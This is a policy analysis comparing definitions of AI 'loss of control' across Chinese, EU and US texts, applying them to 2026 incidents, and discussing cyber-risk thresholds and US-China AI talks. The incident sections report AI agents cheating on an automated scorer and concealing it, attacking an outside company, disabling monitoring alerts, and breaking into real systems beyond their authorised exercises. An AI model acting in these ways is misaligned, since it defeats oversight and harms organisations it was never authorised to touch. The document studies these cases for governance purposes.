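The Chinese word for loss of control is *shikong*. In December 2025, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing published a study of the term by Li Qiang, a military law scholar (not the Chinese premier). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* found "no established definition" of *shikong* for AI in Chinese literature. Writers usually define control and treat anything that falls short of it as *shikong*.

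Li proposed calling a system out of control if either it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or people are "unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention". Like the EU's wording, this sets no minimum for how much harm results or how long the loss lasts, so a navigation app that sent a driver to the wrong town would arguably meet the first condition.

Li then listed two narrower meanings from Chinese policy documents. One is "behavioural" loss of control, in which an AI agent leaves its planned course and causes unpredictable physical consequences. The word "physical" seems to exclude a break-in that only exposed data. The other meaning comes from China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which uses *shikong* for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to extremists and terrorists.

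An American lawyer would call that misuse, because the model does exactly what its user asks. The Chinese usage resembles one in the nuclear industry, where Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" can mean the loss of radioactive material. In both cases, a dangerous substance has escaped rather than a machine. The difference between Chinese and American usage could cause trouble in a bilateral agreement. If both governments promised to prevent "loss of control", the Chinese text might cover a terrorist who used a model to design a weapon, while the English text did not.

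The framework also describes a risk much closer to the Western idea of a runaway AI. It warns that AI might in future make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humanity for control. The Chinese heading puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, which the English translation drops. The heading also uses a phrase that means breaking away from human control instead of *shikong*, which the framework uses elsewhere for risks to human survival. Readers of the English version would not notice this difference.

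Self-awareness would work poorly in a shared definition because there is no agreed test for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids the problem by describing capabilities only by a system's observable behavior, without assuming anything about consciousness. The other items in the Chinese passage would be easier to use because evaluators can check whether a system acquires resources or copies itself without deciding whether it is aware.

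The framework's countermeasures include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a principle that humans should keep the final authority over decisions, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, read the text as bringing existential risks into Chinese policy. Sheehan and Singer also see a worry that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Communist Party's control.

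Finally, Li suggested borrowing two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains, equips or supports a group and also helps organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" over a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. Li proposed replacing the armed group in these tests with "the AI system".

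The effective control test fits AI agents badly. People use agents because they carry out many steps that nobody has ordered individually, so most of what an agent does would fall outside effective control even when it works perfectly. Under the overall control test, a developer would nearly always have control, even during a disaster, because it trains its agents, equips them and assigns their tasks. Courts also use these tests to assign blame, and a company that adopted the effective control test could deny responsibility for anything it had not specifically ordered.

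### Xi Jinping's remarks

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI "always under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by Chinese officials and scientists, quotes the speech and presents it as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI is a US research institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI.

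Specialists on China were less certain. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of short commentaries, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called Xi's remark his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. Xi had also spoken of losing control at a Politburo study session in January, but he was referring to future technologies in general. Arcesati thought the remark probably concerned AI systems going wrong. But "controllable" has long been a common word in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She did not think the speech showed that China's leaders share AI safety researchers' worries about misalignment.

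Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, gave more weight to the speech. Lu noted that leaders had usually left safety to the end of their remarks on AI, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place and distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones. Arcesati also thought the distinction might reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves. Lu linked the change to Chinese models catching up with American ones, which makes their dangers a more immediate problem for Beijing, but left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

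The speech is not enough to settle the dispute, because Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in the same passage as measures against "abuses and malicious use", and all three would be useful against both a runaway system and a terrorist using a chatbot. Chinese regulators' next actions would be better evidence. Arcesati suggested watching for either faster research on technical safety or tighter control of the industry.

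The day before the speech, *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, published an essay that suggests a broader meaning of losing control. In Arcesati's reading, the essay treats preserving human judgment, "subjectivity" and power as part of human control, whereas Western debates focus on the threat from superintelligence. On this view, people could lose control of AI even if no system disobeyed them.

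### Dependence on many systems

Some Western researchers have a similar concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, from "passive" loss, in which people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that they can no longer exercise control. Its section on loss of control covers only the active kind, and Uuk and colleagues made the same choice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI gaining it, and that most definitions don't explain what "control" was in the first place.

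Suppose a country's banks, hospitals and power companies each hand their daily decisions to AI. Every system does what its operator wants, and any operator could switch its own system off. But the staff who used to make those decisions have gone, and switching off all the systems at once would bring the country to a halt. Under the EU's wording, nobody has lost the ability to direct or shut down "a model". Li's definition would not clearly apply either, since each system follows its intended objectives. The concern in *Qiushi* would apply, because people no longer make many of the decisions that keep the country running.

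Testing models before release would not detect this danger, because none of the models in the example is defective. A government that wanted to prevent it would need rules on where organisations may use AI and how many staff they must keep who can do the work without it. An agreement between rivals on strict tests for runaway models would not address dependence, and one side might wrongly believe it did.

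### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automated scorer worked. These figures come from Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of three outside investigators. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

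Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and a fourth later. Four different Claude models, each working alone, had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

The table applies each definition to both cases.

| Definition | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models | Words that decide it |
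|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | "Extremely costly or impossible" |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | "Reliably direct" |
| EU Code, limited to systemic risks | Probably not | Probably not | "Significant impact" on the EU market |
| SB 53, route to catastrophe | Possibly | Probably not | "Evading" |
| SB 53, duty to report a loss of control | No | No | "Death or bodily injury" |
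| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | Yes | "Beyond the scope intended" |
| Stix and colleagues | No, a Deviation | No, a Deviation | Damage of $1.4 billion |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Arguable | Arguable | "No longer able" |
| Uuk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | "Predict or steer" |
| Tsinghua CISS, proposed definition | Yes | Arguable | "Human-intended objectives" |
| Companies' wording on misalignment | Yes | Yes | "Misaligned" |

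The incidents fall short of the international definition because people regained control, apparently without extreme cost. But they undermine a claim in the same report, whose experts wrote early in 2026 that AI agents could not yet work alone long enough to cause a loss of control. Within months, OpenAI's agents had worked on a joint project for days. The Claude models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time.

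Under the Institute for Security and Technology's wording, whether a developer lost control depends on the moment chosen. While the attack on Hugging Face was under way, OpenAI did not know about it and so could not prevent the damage. Once it knew, it presumably could. Anthropic took much longer to learn of its earliest incident, which happened in January and was found only after a search of old records in August. Li's definition also leaves it unclear whether a developer was "unable" to exercise effective oversight if it could have intervened but did not know it needed to. The first half of that definition is clearer for OpenAI, which did not intend its agents to attack another company, than for Anthropic, whose models were pursuing the exercise they had been given, though against the wrong targets.

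A later disclosure may be a clearer case of lost oversight. According to the lawsuit that Boone describes, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. People cannot effectively oversee a system that can switch off their monitoring, so the case would meet the second half of Li's definition even if the agents harmed no one.

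California's SB 53 was of little use in either case. A state emergency services official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the reporting rules in California, New York or Illinois.

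The uncertainty comes mostly from the rule on models that deceive their developers, which applies even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their main target was the automated scorer. A lawyer could argue that deceiving a company's scoring software amounts to deceiving the company, but the state would still have to show that the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely.

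California's attorney general instead sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. The complaint refers to OpenAI's "loss of control" but dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. This reasoning is close to the overall control test, since it holds the developer responsible for agents that the developer trained and equipped but did not order to attack. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

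Anthropic's incidents show how hard it is to tell a malfunction from something more like intent. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", persisting with a task even when it could cause harm. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

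The models also behaved differently. One stopped as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real, although it continued in most reruns. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Claude Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and in later experiments it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A definition based on intent might treat these as three different kinds of event, even though each model broke into a system without authorisation.

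Anthropic tried to tell the cases apart by studying the models' written reasoning, rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. Some of the results were only weak evidence of what had caused the behaviour. Unless Anthropic shared this material, a rival government would have to judge from the break-ins alone.

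## Can different thresholds be put on one scale?

Researchers can convert some company thresholds into a common unit, but no single unit works for every danger. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues measured cyber risk in dollars of expected harm per year and automated AI research by its rate of progress. They could not produce a figure for biological weapons. Their dollar estimate depends heavily on guesses, so their most useful proposal may be a simple, standard hacking test that a model either completes or doesn't.

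They use "harmonization" to mean a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

### Capabilities and outcomes

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by attacking "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

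Google DeepMind's threshold instead describes an outcome, in which the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In an earlier version of its policy, it mentioned cyberattacks but said the right threshold was still unclear. It dropped the category in February 2026 without deciding on one.

Suppose a model can break into a typical company's network on its own, but each attempt is so expensive that criminals use it for only 100 extra attempts a year. If 20 succeed and each costs the victim $1 million, the model adds $20 million of harm a year. OpenAI would probably class it as High because it automates whole attacks on defended targets. Google DeepMind might not consider $20 million severe. If computing became much cheaper and criminals made a million extra attempts a year with the same success rate,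 the same model would add $200 billion of harm.

Anterola and colleagues found a real mismatch in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same hacking test, and Anthropic chose to restrict it, but no threshold required the company to do so.

### How the expected-harm calculation works

To compare the two kinds of threshold, Anterola and colleagues start with a simple formula for each type of attack:

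E[H] = N × P × h

E[H] is the expected harm per year, N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that each attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They estimate the expected harm with and without AI, and add up the differences across all types of attack. They then multiply the total by s, which measures how easily attackers can use the model and equals 1 when the public has access through a company's online service.

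Their baseline is $500 billion, an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of what cybercrime costs the world each year without AI. The estimate combines surveys of British and American victims with global spending on cybersecurity, and its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report a crime.

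Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. They assumed 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which comes to $100 billion. They then assumed that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would produce 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed:

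5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The ten types together add $67.9 billion a year. The table shows how this total changes depending on how the company releases the model. In the "trusted users" row, the multiplier is lowest for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest for government hackers, who could pose as legitimate customers.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier (s) | Added harm per year |
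|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Full public access would add about $67.9 billion in harm, so to keep the added harm below $1 billion, the company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion). It could still serve nearly all of its customers if it managed to exclude the people who would use the model for attacks.

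### Problems with the dollar figure

Apart from the $500 billion baseline, nearly all of these inputs are the researchers' own estimates, which they call illustrative. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the total would equal $500 billion, and they did not base the release multipliers on measurements. Changing only the baseline makes a large difference to the permitted level of access, which rises to about 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and falls to about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

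Some of the assumptions probably make the total too high. The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, who could use it to block fraudulent emails or repair software. The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from a simulated network with nobody defending it. When the researchers instead multiplied estimates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%.

The estimate may be too low because it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts also began to succeed 60% of the time, that type of attack would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

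A larger problem is that the comparison mixes two different measures. The $1 billion limit in the state laws' definition of a catastrophe applies to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total for millions of separate crimes. For example, $19.2 billion of the total comes from 1.9 million successful password thefts and account takeovers costing $10,000 each, far below the legal limit. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

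The attack on a water utility in the earlier example would fall under a different category, disruption of critical infrastructure. In the calculation, AI adds only about $7 million a year to that category, roughly one ten-thousandth of the total. A company could therefore meet the $1 billion target mainly by preventing fraud, while doing little about the attacks people usually mean by AI catastrophes.

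Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators in other industries set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, so that frequent small losses don't obscure the risk of a rare disaster. An AI rule could similarly limit the yearly chance of any single attack causing more than $1 billion in damage and deal with ordinary fraud separately.

### A hacking test as a tripwire

Anterola and colleagues propose a tripwire instead of having regulators base release decisions on the dollar figure. The tripwire uses The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the simulation. If a model completes the whole attack even once within a fixed budget, its developer would have to add stronger safeguards.

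*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to collect passwords and move between computers to steal data from a protected database. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The network is easier to attack than many real targets because it has known weaknesses and no security staff defending it.

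The budget is 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It has to be fixed because models get further when they can work for longer. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The testers say in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million. Without a fixed budget, a company could keep its model below the threshold by ending the test early, while a rival could get the same model over it by paying for more tokens. The software that lets the model use tools also has to be the same in every test.

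However, the same number of tokens costs more on some models than on others. AISI estimated that a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal with $85 could therefore give the cheaper model about 70 times the test's token budget. Tokens are a good unit for comparing tests, but money is a better guide to what an attacker could afford.

The table shows several models' results. The one for Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes from a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

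| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 (AISI reports 3 of 10) |
| Mythos Preview, later version | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 got almost equally far on average, but only Kimi K3 crossed the tripwire. Anterola and colleagues tried to stop one lucky run from deciding the result. Their rule uses a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that would fit the test results, and applies only if the bottom of that range is above zero. But their statistical method puts the bottom above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run is still enough.

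The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed at least once in ten runs about 40% of the time, so two honest laboratories could easily disagree about it. With 60 runs, each laboratory would have about a 95% chance of seeing a success. The researchers say testers should fix the number of runs in advance, but they do not specify a number.

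The tripwire also has little connection to the dollar estimate. Under the researchers' assumptions, even a model that never completed the attack would add $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly by helping with fraud. If $1 billion were the real limit, the threshold would have to be far lower. Anterola and colleagues instead defend the tripwire on the grounds that no model completed the attack before 2026, so the first success marked a clear change in ability, and that a yes-or-no result is harder to dispute than a chosen percentage.

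Rivals could also check it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the joint assessment of Kimi K3, shows that two Western governments could run the test on a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company. They could not have checked a claim that Moonshot had cut attackers' access to 1.5%. Doing so would have required the company's private records of how often banned users got new accounts, how often people got around its filters, and how well it protected the model from theft.

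But a tripwire is useful only if the developer can still respond when a model crosses it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights. Developers of open-weight models would therefore have to run the test before release, while they can still hold the model back.

The test is also becoming too easy. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a harder simulation, in every completed run. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, no security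 team was watching, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Even so, a model that can do this is far beyond the original tripwire.

Anterola and colleagues expected to need higher thresholds. They suggest a series, with separate levels for finding and exploiting unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended networks. Zero Energy, or a version of it with active defenders, might serve as the test for the second level. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the test at least distinguishes between recent models.

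### Why the method gives no number for biology

The formula for expected harm can in principle be applied to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but researchers have almost no data to put into it. The yearly number of attempted sophisticated biological attacks is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the death toll is hypothetical. Biologists have no record comparable to the thousands of real break-ins that cybersecurity researchers can use to correct a bad estimate.

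There is also no biological equivalent of The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues found no test that was still hard for the best models, had been validated by other laboratories, and covered every stage of an attack. For example, leading models score about 52% on one test of practical virology, compared with 22% for human experts, but the test covers only part of the process. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more of it, but other laboratories cannot repeat them.

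Anterola and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on the physical stages of an attack, such as obtaining materials, to keep the overall risk low, because an attacker may have more than one way to complete a stage. If two independent ways each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Automated laboratories could also let a model direct some tasks that now require manual skill.

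They could therefore only describe what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would use those estimates to run thousands of simulations that reflect the experts' uncertainty. A model might cross the threshold if it at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in the most worrying tenth of the simulations, and if most of the improvement came from the physical and hands-on stages. The expert estimates do not exist yet, so companies have no common way of applying the similar wording they use for biological weapons. They are further from agreement than that wording suggests.

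### Measuring the speed of AI research

If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, every other danger could grow faster, and people would have less time to prepare. Anterola and colleagues measured this risk by the speed of progress instead of the harm, because it does not lead to any one kind of disaster.

The three companies already describe this danger in terms of speed. OpenAI's threshold is a model that brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's April 2026 wording, since revised, required the rate of progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" without giving a number.

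OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions can represent the same amount of extra progress. Twice the normal speed for a year produces 24 months of progress in 12, and five times the normal speed for three months produces 15 months of progress in three, so each adds 12 months. Anterola and colleagues chose the second version as the common minimum, so a company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

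The researchers measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. For Anthropic, they took the trend from two earlier models, whose scores rose by about 16 points a year. Opus 4.5 scored 145, and 134 days later, in April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 161. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the trend. Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175. These scores are approximate because the researchers read them off a graph published by Anthropic, which used its own selection of tests.

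A threshold of five times the trend is very lenient. A company that progressed at three times the normal speed for a whole year would gain 24 extra months of progress, twice what the threshold allows, without crossing it. Measuring the total extra progress over a rolling year would fix this.

The threshold also detects faster progress late, because by the time a new model's score shows it, the company already has that model and can use it to speed up research further. A company could also hide faster progress by keeping its best models private or delaying their release. And a high score would not show whether AI had caused the acceleration, since the company might have bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues think very fast progress deserves extra safeguards whatever the cause, which seems right, because defenders would have less time to respond.

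### Limits on risk and margins of safety

Koessler et al. and Raman et al. both wanted thresholds to reflect likely harm, but disagreed about how to handle uncertainty and whether to count benefits.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on risk should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allowed more risk than its own limit, yet keep the threshold because the abilities were very useful or the estimate looked unreliable. This is sensible when the data are poor, but it also gives a company an easy excuse to ignore unfavorable estimates. They also suggest having different experts each estimate one stage of an attack, so that no single person could adjust the final figure to suit the company.

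They also describe a system with two limits, which nuclear and shipping regulators use. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. An AI regulator could use the lower limit for risks that are hard to estimate and ban only the clearest cases.

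Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, called for "good, not perfect" thresholds that leave a margin for error. For open-weight models, they suggested setting the threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. They also proposed comparing a limit with the top of the range of plausible results instead of the average. Under this rule, if a trial found that a model probably made attackers 1.3 times as successful, but could have made them twice as successful, a company with a limit of 1.5 would have to act or collect better evidence.

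Their definition of intolerable risk is much wider than the companies', covering mass discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, they would draw the line at a model that can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks, or that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt. These descriptions would cover many models, but a rival would find them as hard to apply as the companies' own wording.

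The researchers disagree on how much safeguards should count. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, safety filters cut the added harm from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion. Raman and colleagues say that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can get round nearly all of them. Under their approach, a filtered model and an unfiltered one could fall on the same side of the threshold. Raman and colleagues also say that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, whereas Koessler and colleagues expect regulators to weigh benefits when they set the limit.

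### Are the numbers false precision?

Critics of numerical limits argue that the figures look far more certain than they are. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for new or very rare disasters tend to give "a very broad plausible range." Jackson and colleagues explain that the methods used for nuclear plants assume engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose AI model that people use in millions of settings. Ziosi and colleagues add that AI changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form. A figure such as $67.9 billion is especially open to this criticism because the baseline used to calculate it could be five times too high.

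Supporters reply that companies already decide how much risk to accept every time they release a model. Putting a number on that risk lets others see and challenge the assumptions. Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem, and in 1975 an American study estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it into smaller failures and estimating the chance of each. Researchers can do much the same for cyberattacks, because they have records of many of the smaller steps. They mostly lack such records for biological attacks, so the criticism is much stronger there.

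Rough numbers can also support firm conclusions if the result is far enough from the limit. Under the researchers' other assumptions, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add at least $13.6 billion a year even with the lowest baseline, well above the $1 billion limit. Access for trusted users would add between $0.06 billion and $0.63 billion, so a company whose identity checks were half as effective as assumed could exceed the limit. Anterola and colleagues therefore make a strong claim only about public access.

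Close cases would be the hardest for rivals to settle. If the US and Chinese governments used the same formula, each could choose reasonable inputs under which its own companies' models passed and the other's failed. They would have less room to do this with a hacking test that both could run, if they first agreed on the network, the budget and the number of attempts.

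## What have the United States, China and others agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to hold regular official talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. US officials reported two further understandings from a November summit in Shenzhen, one on "minimum guardrails" and one on military decisions. None of these agreements contains an operational threshold. Scientists from both countries have written more specific limits, but those limits don't bind either government.

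### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides did not issue a joint statement or agree on any projects or rules.

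The talks stalled partly because the two governments sent different kinds of people. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with the technology agencies in support. China seemed to treat the talks, like earlier talks on climate, as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States. Singer works at a Washington think tank, and a Chinese official might reply that chip controls were a fair subject for a meeting about AI. Even so, the two sides were unlikely to agree on a definition of extreme risk when only the American delegation had come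 to discuss it.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. They reached one agreement in that time, at a summit in Lima in November 2024, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this statement. If so, the talks were less of a failure than Singer suggests.

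The nuclear statement is the clearest limit the two countries have agreed on. It plainly rules out a system that launches missiles by itself, but is less clear about AI that advises the person who decides. For example, an AI system might read radar and satellite data, report that missiles are on their way, and recommend a counterstrike to a president who has ten minutes to respond and no time to check the system's work. If the president approved the strike, the arrangement would still seem to comply, because a human made the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

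The statement also included no means of verification, so each government would have to take the other's word about what its command systems do.

### From a decision to talk to an incident channel

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, but China did not say what it would cover. The White House had not announced a dialogue. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to adopt them while the countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. China had not confirmed that the dialogue would cover this.

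Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after four months. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably the first in the new series.

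Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 meeting in Geneva, but the new negotiators, Bessent and He, also lead their countries' trade talks. Economic officials have more authority to make deals, but they may also be more tempted to exchange safety promises for access to chips. Singer had argued in May that Washington should reject any such bargain.

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments published accounts of what they had agreed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The two texts, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China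 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely apart from the name of the technology and the slight difference in dates.

The agreed wording is looser than what Bessent had proposed six days earlier. He proposed a notification system, which suggests that each government would have to tell the other about certain events, but the two governments agreed on a communication channel, which either could leave unused. His proposal also covered only incidents that threaten national security, a condition that neither government's text on the channel repeats. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

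The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why this matters. An American official could call it a domestic crime, since one American company's agents attacked another American company, and see no reason to tell Beijing. A Chinese official could reply that the same agents might have attacked a Chinese company next. Both positions fit the wording. The US government could also have reported only what it knew, and OpenAI had no clear duty to tell even California about the attack. A hotline between governments will be little use for such incidents unless companies have to tell their own governments quickly.

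Sun thought the channel could still help early in a crisis, when one side might mistake a malfunction for an attack. He said it would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents. The classification scheme could supply the missing threshold. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the two governments could easily set up a notification system but doubted that they would use it well. Lim and Kok recall a bad precedent from 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

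### The term "super intelligence"

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Trump had begun promoting the new name that month because he disliked the old one. China kept the term "artificial intelligence" in its own announcements. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short report by the state news agency on the same agreement, uses that term throughout and does not mention a change of name.

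Neither Trump nor Xi seems to have defined the new term, "superintelligence". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes it as Trump's preferred label for AI, and the White House used it in the same way. Researchers have long used it much more narrowly, for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

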